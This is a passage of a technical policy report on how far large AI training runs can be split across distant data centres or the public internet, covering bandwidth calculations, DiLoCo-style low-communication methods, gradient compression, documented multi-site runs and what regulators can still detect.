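The original efficiency limit assumes servers of eight H100s, with much slower links between servers than within them. NVIDIA now uses fast links to join 72 chips in a rack. Huawei joins 384, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and Google joins thousands.

The formula for the efficiency limit gives a rough idea of the effect. By Nesov's figures for Rubin, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's for the H100, one of NVIDIA's Rubin chips has nearly nine times the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic and 6.6 times its memory bandwidth. The Rubin chip's link to other racks is about four times as fast. Those improvements alone would not quite double the limit. The limit also grows with the square of the number of chips that share fast links, so going from eight chips to 72 multiplies it by another 81. Together, the two changes would raise the limit from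 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which is roughly where latency starts to cut efficiency.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation suggests a smaller gain. When they connected an unlimited number of H100s with links as fast as those inside a server, training stayed efficient up to 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10<sup>29</sup> for mixture-of-experts models. A fair range for current hardware is therefore 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, even with the cautious batch-size law. Nesov projects that runs will reach 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2031, which is still below that range.

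### Whether either limit is a natural brake

A government can't count on either limit to constrain training in a single cluster this decade. Runs will probably pass the lower limit, 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, in about 2028, but this should barely affect developers with rack-scale hardware. Developers still using eight-chip servers would face rising costs but could still do larger runs. The latency limit is thousands of times larger than today's runs, and larger batches would raise it further.

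Other shortages are likely to limit training runs sooner. At the H100 rental prices of September 2024, a run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Text may run out even earlier. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion tokens of unique training data, while a 2028 model of the kind in the projection would ideally use 900 trillion. Limited power at each site is already pushing developers to split runs between sites.

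## Judging whether a run can be split between distant data centres

Developers split runs mainly to find enough power, which is slow to obtain at a single site. In the United States, a request to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Utilities are also wary of very large contracts, because an AI company could go bankrupt and leave them with equipment that nobody needs. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work". The American grid has spare capacity, but it is scattered. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the grid could take another 76 gigawatts of data centres if they agreed to cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

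Meta engineers Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) write in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that power and grid limits are forcing the company to plan training runs across several regions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that land and building permits add to the pressure.

### The test

When two sites each hold whole copies of the model, they need to exchange only their gradient totals. Each site averages half of the gradient and sends the result back, so the link carries one full gradient each way and the data crosses the gap twice:

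exchange time = (weights × bits per weight ÷ bandwidth) + round-trip delay

Splitting a run between distant data centres works if exchanging data between them takes a small fraction of a training step, or if the chips can do arithmetic during the exchange.

Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B half in Wisconsin and half in Atlanta, which Microsoft has linked. The gradient is 810 GB, or 6.5 terabits, and each training step took 6.2 seconds. If Meta accepted a 5% slowdown, each exchange could take 0.31 seconds. The signal's round trip takes 0.011 seconds of that, so the link would need about 22 Tb/s each way, less than half the capacity of one pair of fibres. If the sites were 10,000 km apart, almost nine times as far, the link would need 31 Tb/s, about 40% more. If the whole exchange overlapped with the backward pass, 1.6 Tb/s would be enough at either distance.

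Bandwidth matters much more than distance. A developer needs more bandwidth as the model grows, and also as the number of chips grows, because more chips finish each step sooner. Larger batches make a split easier because they lengthen each step.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to split this way. Each token passes through only a few experts, but the gradient covers all of them. Epoch AI puts the ratio of total to active weights at 18 for DeepSeek-V3, so it needs 18 times the bandwidth of a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token. A pipeline between sites avoids this because the activations are the same size however many experts there are.

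Li and colleagues compared pipeline parallelism with data parallelism between clusters of H100s, joined by links that could carry only a sixteenth of what the chips could send. The pipeline was 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion weights and 128 experts, but data parallelism was 28% faster for a dense model with 17 billion weights.

The formula also assumes well-designed software. Standard programs pass data around a ring of chips, and each pass takes as long as the slowest link. Li and colleagues simulated rings of 1,024 chips spanning buildings, with 62 exchanges in each training step. With a one-millisecond delay between buildings, equivalent to 200 km of fibre, the 1,023 passes in each exchange take at least a second. Averaging the data within each building first removes most of the transfers between buildings. In a test with the dense model, this made training 7%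 faster on the slowest link, but slightly slower on moderately restricted links because it used more memory.

Long links also lose more data. Meta's links between regions lose packets (the small units into which a network divides data) over 20 times as often as the network inside a building. Each lost packet adds at least one more trip across the link.

### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI applied this reasoning to a run that would need 10 GW, about the power it expects the largest training clusters to use by 2030. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with between 300 and 800 MW to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one. About 4,800 km of fibre would join the data centres in a ring. The estimate runs as follows:

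1. The sites would hold 51,000 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 system, or about 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days, at 30% of their rated speed, they could do 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.
2. That is enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
3. By the law that Bergsma and colleagues found, the critical batch size would be about 1.1 billion tokens. The run would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds.
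4. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1,000 terabits). Sites would send data both ways around the ring at once, so each link would carry about one gradient in each direction.
5. With links of 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), sending the gradient takes 190 ms. The trip around the ring adds 24 ms, for a total of about 220 ms.

An exchange would take less than 5% as long as the arithmetic, so even if the two never overlapped, the run would finish at most five days late.

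Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, and would need about 120 pairs of fibres. Digging the trench accounts for most of the expense, at about $53,000 per kilometre, while the fibre adds $6,700 per kilometre. Epoch AI estimates that laying the cable would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 0.5% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

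The cost estimate leaves out the transceivers that send and receive the light. At 800 Gb/s per channel, each of the 23 links needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, or 345,000 transceivers in all. If each cost $10,000, they would add about $3.5 billion, several times Epoch AI's figure for the whole network. The conclusion still holds, because that would be under 2% of the combined cost of the buildings and racks.

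The batch size is less certain. Bergsma and colleagues based their law on models with at most 3.3 billion weights, and Epoch AI extends it to a model with 72 trillion. If the largest useful batch were 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3's training, each step would last only 0.27 seconds. The exchange would then add about 80% to the training time unless the developer could overlap it with the arithmetic. More fibre would shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 ms that light takes to travel around the ring.

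Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to such a network. Links between sites add a point of failure, and laying fibre across state lines requires many permits. A single site is also a safer investment, because it can run any training method that works over long links, as well as methods that don't. Above 10 GW, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a network of sites, each ranging from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

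*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's gigawatt-scale campus in New Albany, Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings work as one machine. Meta trained its Muse models there and is expanding the campus to about a million GPUs.

### Runs that developers have already split

Google was early to train a leading model across several data centres. According to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, it trained its first Gemini models on groups of 4,096 TPUs, with one copy of the model per group, and used data parallelism to join groups in different data centres. The groups trained synchronously, exchanging gradients in every step. Epoch AI believes the data centre buildings used for Gemini 2.5 were close together, perhaps on one campus. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI also used several data centres for GPT-4.5.

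Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several. Li and colleagues report that Meta used data parallelism between buildings and kept the methods that communicate more within each building. Only 11.3% of the traffic passed between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages took at least 85 µs between buildings and 40 µs within them, so the buildings must have been close together.

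NVIDIA tested a much longer distance by training Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs divided between two data centres about 1,000 km apart. Training ran at over 96% of the speed of a single data centre. This shows that distance alone is no obstacle, but not that the same link would be enough for a leading model. With 100,000 GPUs and the same batch size, each step would be over 30 times shorter, leaving the link that much less time to carry the gradient.

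Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta covers a similar distance. According to GeekWire, Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites to train models jointly, so they are the closest existing counterpart to Epoch AI's design.

Smaller organisations can now get fast links too. In October 2026, the data centre company WhiteFiber began selling access to two sites 83 km apart as a single cluster. Lagonsin reports that the link has a bandwidth of 136 Tb/s and a guaranteed round-trip delay of 0.9 ms. Light alone takes 0.83 ms to make the round trip, so the equipment adds very little. The link uses 12 strands of *dark fibre*, which is fibre that a telecoms company has laid but is not using. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a 57.6 Tb/s link for AI research between two data centres 300 km apart, with plans for more than 138 Tb/s.

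The longest documented split is by Core Automation, a lab that former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded to automate AI research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In November 2026 it trained a model with roughly 32 billion weights on two sites about 9,000 miles (14,500 km) apart, connected at only 25 Gb/s. At 16 bits per weight, one full gradient takes 20.5 seconds to send over that connection. Round-trip latency adds 0.145 seconds, less than 1% of the total, so even at this distance nearly all of the difficulty comes from limited bandwidth.

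Ordinary data parallelism could hide an exchange of that length only if each step lasted about 31 seconds. With batches of 16.8 million tokens and chips running as fast as Meta's did, about 260 H100s would finish a step in that time. A larger run over the same connection would have to exchange less data. Core Automation calls its sites "compute islands". Google DeepMind (2026) uses a similar term for sites that train largely on their own and exchange results only occasionally. The next section explains this method, called DiLoCo.

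The table shows how long each link would take to exchange the gradient of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training step took 6.2 seconds.

| Link | Distance | Bandwidth | Round trip | Time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 Tb/s | 0.9 ms | 0.05 s |
| Internet2 | 300 km | 57.6 Tb/s | 3 ms | 0.12 s |
| One pair of fibres, Wisconsin to Atlanta | 1,130 km | 51 Tb/s | 11.3 ms | 0.14 s |
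| Core Automation | 14,500 km | 25 Gb/s | 145 ms | 4.3 minutes |

On any of the first three links, a developer could run ordinary data parallelism with a slowdown of about 2% or less.

### Chinese runs

The best-documented Chinese case comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the National University of Defense Technology. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 100 billion weights for 33 days on nine clusters, with over 10,000 AI chips of several types. Splitting the run added less than 6% to the training time.

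The links between clusters had as little as a hundredth of the bandwidth of the links within each cluster. Each exchange involved about 400 GB, which takes more than five minutes at 10 Gb/s, the speed the researchers used in one test. They therefore let each cluster train by itself for many steps and then send its changes to a central server, without waiting for slower clusters. The server also kept failures from spreading. One new cluster failed 31 times during the run, while none of the other eight failed more than four times.

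Developers have reasons other than power to split a run. Large groups of identical chips are scarce, and most jobs on a cluster need fewer than 100 chips, so a developer often has several small clusters rather than one big one. Small clusters also need simpler networks. Connecting 10,000 chips in a single cluster takes about 400 switches, while connecting them as ten separate clusters of 1,000 takes 240 in total.

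The run was modest by current standards. The nine clusters had a combined rated speed of about 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. Even if they had run at that speed for all 33 days, they would have done 9.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

### Work that is easier to split

Developers spend a growing share of their compute on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. One set of chips produces the attempts and another updates the weights. The second set sends new weights to the first from time to time and receives text back, so the two don't need to exchange gradients.

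*TensorHub* (2026) tested a split run with a model of 9 billion weights, using 16 GPUs for training in one data centre and 8 GPUs for producing attempts in another. Each machine had a 200 Gb/s connection between the sites. Sending a copy of the weights at that speed takes 0.7 seconds, and a full training step took 60 seconds. Epoch AI considers its own design a worst case because it assumes that all 10 GW goes to ordinary training and none to producing attempts.

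*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes how academic researchers trained a model with 0.6 billion weights across three public supercomputers (LUMI in Finland, Frontier in Tennessee and Snellius in the Netherlands). Public supercomputers give each project only a limited share of their time, so the researchers wanted to combine several shares. The model is tiny, but the case shows that a single run can use sites under three operators and three governments.

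### What a regulator can still see

A rule based on the number of chips in one building would already have missed part of Llama 4's training run. A rule based on the number of chips on a whole campus would cover Prometheus but could miss a run split between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. A threshold on a run's total FLOP would include the computation at all sites, though a regulator would have to add it up.

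The sites themselves are hard to hide. The smallest in Epoch AI's design would use about 300 MW and hold 110,000 GPUs. A government can identify large sites and the links between them, since outside analysts have already done so. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* identified four Google sites around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away. It estimated their power use and described the fibre that Google was installing to connect them.

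If a developer used many small sites instead, network ports or memory would limit how small each site could be. Every site in the ring has to pass on the whole gradient, however few chips it has. With links of 6 Pb/s in both directions around the ring, a site would need over 400 racks, or about 80 MW, just to have enough network ports. A developer who overlapped the exchange with the backward pass could use far slower links, and memory would then be the limit. At ten bytes per weight, a copy of the 72-trillion-weight model needs 720 TB, which would take about 54 racks drawing roughly 10 MW.

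A 10 GW run could use nearly a thousand sites, each no larger than an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI sees little benefit in sites that small, "except perhaps for concealing them". But the developer would still have to connect them all with dedicated fibre and buy 3.7 million GPUs, and those purchases would be easier to notice than any one building.

Fibre is a less reliable sign than buildings. A new 4,800 km trench would be obvious, but WhiteFiber needed no trench because it used fibre already in the ground. The evidence for a link like that is a contract with a telecoms company, which a regulator could ask to see. Core Automation's 25 Gb/s connection is too small to stand out among ordinary business traffic. Its two sites are so far apart that they are probably in different countries. If so, neither government could inspect the whole run without the other's help.

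## Cutting the traffic between sites

A developer with a link as slow as Core Automation's can let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, compress what the sites send, or split the model's layers between sites and shrink the activations they exchange. Most of these methods make the trained model slightly worse or require extra compute to compensate.

### Training alone between exchanges

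Much of the later work builds on DiLoCo, short for *distributed low-communication* training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, organise training into rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each site takes *H* ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. These are the *inner steps*.
3. Each site subtracts the weights it started with from the weights it now has. The result is its accumulated change, which takes up as much data as one gradient.
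4. The sites average their accumulated changes.
5. An *outer optimiser* uses the average to update the weights from the start of the round, and every site begins the next round from the result.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into new weights. For the inner steps, DiLoCo uses AdamW, a standard choice for language models. Its outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total of past changes so that the weights keep moving in directions that successive rounds agree on:

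running total = 0.9 × running total + average change

new weights = old weights + 0.7 × (average change + 0.9 × running total)

Simply adopting the average of the sites' weights, as earlier methods did, gave clearly worse results.

The researchers trained a model with 150 million weights for 24,000 steps, then trained it across eight simulated sites for another 64,000 steps with *H* = 500. They measured *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 does about as well as one choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism, with the same data and compute but 500 times as much communication, reached 15.30. Spending the same compute on eight times as many steps with smaller batches gave 14.72. That would have taken eight times as long, but it shows that DiLoCo uses compute less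 efficiently than the best slow method.

The method also worked well when sites communicated rarely or lost messages. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly losing half of the sites' messages raised it by 2.1%. The models were small, though, with at most 400 million weights.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo cuts the total traffic but not the peak, because the sites still send a full set of changes at once at the end of each round. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with steps of 26 seconds. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, data parallelism needed a link of 324 Gb/s. DiLoCo with 100 inner steps needed 34 Gb/s, about a tenth as much, although its sites exchange data only a hundredth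 as often. The saving in bandwidth is smaller because data parallelism can do most of each exchange during the same step's arithmetic, while DiLoCo's sites wait through most of theirs.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the wait:

1. The developer divides the model into pieces of a few layers each.
2. The sites exchange each piece every *H* steps, but the pieces take turns. With two pieces and *H* = 100, the sites exchange one piece at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350.
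3. The sites go on training while a piece is in transit.
4. A fixed number of steps later, the average arrives. Each site applies the outer optimiser to the piece as it stood at the last exchange, then blends the result with its own current version, which has changed in the meantime.

The delay in the last step does little harm. For a model with 500 million weights, allowing an exchange to take up to ten steps raised the *loss* by less than 0.2%. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and most of the studies below report it. The researchers still advise against delays of more than five steps, because longer delays hardly improve chip use.

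In the largest comparison by data, two sites trained a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens. They took 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent each value in 4 bits instead of 16. The final loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism, but the sites exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Exchanging 100 times less often and using a quarter of the bits reduced the traffic 400-fold. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, keeping chips 95% busy required 1 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with about 300 Gb/s for data parallelism.

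### Letting each site run at its own pace

In both of these methods, one slow or broken site still holds up the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo* removes that dependence. A Google team describes it in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site, or *learner*, trains continuously. A central program called the *syncer* holds the shared weights and runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. An update to one piece of the model goes as follows:

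1. After every step, each learner tells the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each piece.
2. When a piece is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported. In most of the tests, one was enough.
3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. The team calls this the *grace window*.
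4. The syncer collects the piece from the learners that have reported and averages their changes, giving each learner a weight of tokens × (tokens ÷ steps). Learners that have processed more data count for more.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new piece to the learners, which overwrite their own versions and carry on.

The spare time is what remains of the permitted delay after the syncer reaches its quorum and exchanges the piece. For example, if each step takes 10 seconds and an update may take two steps, the permitted delay is 20 seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 5 seconds and the exchange takes 8, the syncer can wait up to 7 more seconds without delaying training.

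The grace window turned out to matter a great deal. The team trained a model with 2 billion weights on eight learners, using two types of Google's TPU chips that ran at different speeds:

| Rule for the syncer | Time spent on useful work | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
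| Proceed after one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the syncer usually updated the model from one learner at a time, and quality suffered.

The team also simulated a run on 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With data parallelism, the run spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could drop broken chips and continue with the rest. With eight learners, the figure was 88%. A model with 5 billion weights scored about the same on tests with either method. The team's real hardware had only thousands of chips.

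A run of this kind can also use spare chips for part of the day. In one experiment, half of the run's compute came from periods when the number of learners rose from four to 16. Training took 38% less time than with four learners throughout, while data parallelism with the same extra chips saved 20%. Google DeepMind says the system reached one training result more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have, because the exchanges happen during long stretches of computation.

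### Compressing what the sites send

Developers can shrink each exchange by using fewer bits for each value (*quantisation*). The 4-bit format in Streaming DiLoCo uses one bit for the sign of each change and three for its rough size. The sites convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them, so rounding errors don't build up. In tests on the model with 500 million weights, going from 32 bits to 4 had no visible effect on quality.

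Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, tested how few bits per value can be sent before training suffers. After 40 rounds in a simulation with four sites and a tiny network of 22,000 weights, 5 bits per value raised the loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. After 640 rounds, the penalty for 4 bits had grown to 86%, because the central hub updated its own copy of the network with exact values while the sites received rounded ones, and the copies drifted apart. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded values as the sites.

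A language model with 70 million weights did just as well with 1 bit per value, but Reddy tested only the start of training, in a single run. The experiments suggest that training needs between 1 and 5 bits per value. For large models, the billion-weight result at 4 bits is better evidence than either of these tests.

Low-bit formats also depend on a few values arriving intact. Reddy's format gives each group of 32 values a shared 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per value. Errors in one in a million scale bits ended the language model's run, while errors in one in a hundred of the other bits did no harm.

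A site can also leave out most of the values (*sparsification*). It may send a random selection or only the largest changes, which is known as *top-k*. Both lowered quality in the tests by Douillard and colleagues, and random selection was the worse of the two. The usual remedy is *error feedback*, in which each site keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next change:

sent = compress(change + leftover)

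new leftover = change + leftover − sent

Suppose a site sends only values above 1, and one weight changes by 0.3 in every round. Without error feedback, the site would never send the change. Error feedback carries the unsent amount forward, so the total reaches 1.2 in the fourth round and the site sends it. The same formula works for quantisation too, because it recovers what rounding removes.

Epoch AI describes several methods that combine these techniques. CocktailSGD used both quantisation and sparsification to fine-tune (further train) existing models with up to 20 billion weights. SparseLoCo adds both to DiLoCo. Some researchers have tried sending 1 bit per value, but nobody has yet shown that it works at scale.

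### An example with 100 billion weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights, keeps a full copy at each site and takes 10 seconds per step. With batches of 16.8 million tokens, and chips running as fast as Meta's did for Llama 3.1, the developer would need about 2,500 H100s across all the sites. Each row of the table adds one saving to those above it.

| Method | Data sent per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate, each way |
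|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism at 16 bits | 1,600 Gb | 10 s | 160 Gb/s |
| 100 inner steps | 1,600 Gb | 1,000 s | 1.6 Gb/s |
| 4-bit values | 400 Gb | 1,000 s | 0.4 Gb/s |
| A quarter of the entries | 100 Gb | 1,000 s | 0.1 Gb/s |

Together, the reductions cut the traffic between sites by a factor of 1,600. A good home fibre connection could handle the last rate, though in practice the developer would need somewhat more bandwidth.

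The receiving site needs a record of which entries were sent. Marking every weight as sent or not sent takes 1 bit per weight, which adds another 100 Gb and doubles the rate to 0.2 Gb/s. The return traffic can be even larger. If eight sites each picked a quarter of the entries independently, 90% of the weights would be picked by at least one site, and the average sent back would cover all of those weights unless the hub compressed it again.

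The table also assumes that the link is in constant use. If the sites instead paused training to exchange everything at once, and the developer accepted a 5% slowdown, the 100 Gb would have to cross in 50 seconds, at 2 Gb/s. Streaming avoids this by sending the model in pieces. A model with 108 layers, split into pieces of three layers, has 36 pieces, so one is due about every 28 seconds. If each exchange may take up to five steps, or 50 seconds, the link can carry a steady stream at the average rate.

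Larger models need much faster links if the run is to take no longer. Epoch AI works out the relationship, which for a model ten times larger goes like this:

1. The model needs ten times as many tokens, so the run takes 100 times the compute and 100 times as many chips.
2. Batches roughly double in size, by an older rule in which they grow with the 0.3 power of the training data. Each step therefore involves about 20 times the arithmetic.
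3. With 100 times the chips, a step takes a fifth as long.
4. Each exchange carries ten times as much data in a fifth of the time, so the link needs 50 times the bandwidth.

A model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 5 Gb/s, compared with 0.1 Gb/s for this one. A developer could offset part of the increase by exchanging less often, since Charles and colleagues found that long intervals between exchanges do less harm to larger models.

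### Shrinking what passes between layers

Every method so far requires each site to hold a full copy of the model. At ten bytes per weight, the model in the example needs a terabyte. DiLoCo's outer optimiser adds two more numbers for every weight, though a site can keep most of those in ordinary memory. A home computer with one graphics card has far too little memory for this. A pipeline avoids the problem because each participant holds only a few layers.

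SWARM, the pipeline method of Ryabinin and colleagues, relies on wide layers to make up for slow links. *Protocol Models*, from the start-up Pluralis Research, reduces the data sent by training the model so that each layer's activations stay within a small subspace. A layer 16,384 numbers wide might produce only combinations of 164 fixed patterns. The sender then sends only the amount of each pattern, and the receiver rebuilds the full list of numbers. According to Epoch AI, the method makes activations up to 100 times smaller, and Pluralis has used it to train a model with 8 billion weights.

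When the two halves of Llama 3.1 405B sit at different sites, activations require 89 GB/s in each direction, as calculated earlier. A hundredfold reduction would bring that to 0.9 GB/s, or about 7 Gb/s. DiLoCo, with a full copy of the model at each site, 100 inner steps and 4-bit values, would need about 2.6 Gb/s for the same run, so it still needs less bandwidth at this scale. It also tolerates delay far better, because the sites in a pipeline have to communicate many times in every step.

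Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose sending no activations during training. Their company, Spheroid Labs, splits a model into blocks of layers and trains each block as if it were a separate small model. Each block receives the text so far and the correct next token with random noise added, and learns to recover the token. Different blocks train with different amounts of noise. When the finished model runs, it starts from pure noise, and the blocks remove the noise in turn. Participants only have to average their weights with others training the same block.

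In the main test, which trained a very small model on Wikipedia text, this method reached a loss of 1.359, about 3% higher than the loss of about 1.32 from normal training. The company has not shown how this gap changes with model size. In a simulation of slow connections, the loss was almost the same as with perfect connections when 86% of updates arrived before the deadline (1.913 against 1.910), but it rose to 2.290 when only 22% did.

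### The price in model quality

The more inner steps the sites take, the further their copies drift apart. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, the average of their changes is then less like the update that constant synchronisation would have produced. With a fixed total batch, adding copies also makes each copy's gradients noisier, because each processes less data per step (an eighth of the batch if there are eight copies).

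Charles and colleagues measured this effect on the loss most thoroughly. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four and eight copies and 30 inner steps. At each size they searched for the best batch size and learning rates (which set how far the weights move in each step). They then fitted formulas to the results to predict the best settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, and trained those models with the predicted settings. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism on the same number of tokens.

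| Weights | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not trained |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not trained |

DiLoCo with one copy saves no traffic, yet it beats data parallelism at every size, so the outer optimiser is useful in itself. Comparing DiLoCo with several copies to data parallelism therefore understates the performance lost by splitting a run. Comparing it to DiLoCo with one copy measures that loss better, because both use the outer optimiser.

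The penalty shrinks steadily as models grow to 2.4 billion weights. Extended beyond that size, the fitted curves predict that four copies would overtake data parallelism at roughly 4 billion weights, but at 10 billion they were still 0.3% behind.

 The larger models used predicted settings rather than tuned ones, which may explain the shortfall, or the benefit of size may be levelling off.

For eight copies, the fitted curves cross at about 10 billion weights, but Charles and colleagues trained no model that large with eight copies. A Google team used Decoupled DiLoCo to train models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights with eight learners, and these matched data parallelism on standard tests. But test scores are a coarser measure than loss and could hide a gap of 1%. The team also exchanged each piece every 24 steps, so the result is weak evidence about intervals of 100 steps or more.

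Epoch AI converts the scaling-law results into compute and finds that going from one copy to eight raises the loss about as much as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. The figure depends on model size. In the fitted formula, loss falls with the 0.0985 power of the number of weights, and compute grows with the square of that number. At 2.4 billion weights, eight copies had a loss 1.5% higher than one copy, equivalent to a 1.3-fold cut in compute. At 35 million weights, the gap was 4%, equivalent to a 2.2-fold cut. A developer could make up for a 1.5-fold cut by training for 150 days instead of 100, or by using 50% more chips.

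Epoch AI also extends the estimate to 10,000 copies, suggesting a sixfold penalty. The calculation, which Epoch AI calls naive, assumes that every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the penalty by 1.5. If 10,000 copies shared a batch of 63 million tokens, as large as DeepSeek-V3's, each would process only 6,300 tokens per step, far fewer than in any of the scaling-law runs. The savings in the 100-billion-weight example are uncertain for a similar reason. Experiments support 100 inner steps with 4-bit values for two copies of a billion-weight model, but Epoch AI notes that developers have yet to test many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

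Better optimisers can reduce the quality lost by adding copies. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, compared several optimisers using 8 to 96 copies. They point out that an optimiser such as AdamW rescales each copy's noisy gradient before the sites average the results, whereas ordinary training averages first and then rescales. The two methods therefore differ from the first step, before the copies drift apart. Optimisers that spread the noise evenly, so that no one direction dominates the average, performed best. At 96 copies, they lost up to 6% less quality relative to data parallelism than existing methods did, and the results improved further as models and training data grew. But 96 copies is only about a hundredth of the number in Epoch AI's extrapolation.

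## Estimating how far training over the public internet can go

Several projects have already trained models over the public internet with these methods. The largest by computation, Covenant-72B, appeared in March 2026 and took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is 1/2,700 of Nesov's estimate for the largest models that year. The gap is due partly to slow links, but more to a shortage of contributed chips.

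### The runs so far

The FLOP figures in the table assume six operations per weight per token.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 machines at once, each with 8 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 17 at once, each with at least 8 B200s |
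| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 48 rented A100s |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit values. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists 26 companies and individuals who lent hardware. Their machines trained independently for 38 minutes, then synchronised for 7 minutes, by Epoch AI's figures. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives 8.3 minutes for synchronisation, which means the chips spent 82% of their time computing. Exchanging 10 billion 8-bit values in 8.3 minutes takes about 300 Mb/s in each direction.

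The resulting model, INTELLECT-1, was weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, it scored 32.7% in tests by Lidin and colleagues, compared with 41.7% for Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way with about 40% more compute. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 as roughly equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model of similar date and training compute. Lidin and colleagues also tested a checkpoint of Consilience, from the start-up Nous Research, while that project was still under way. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

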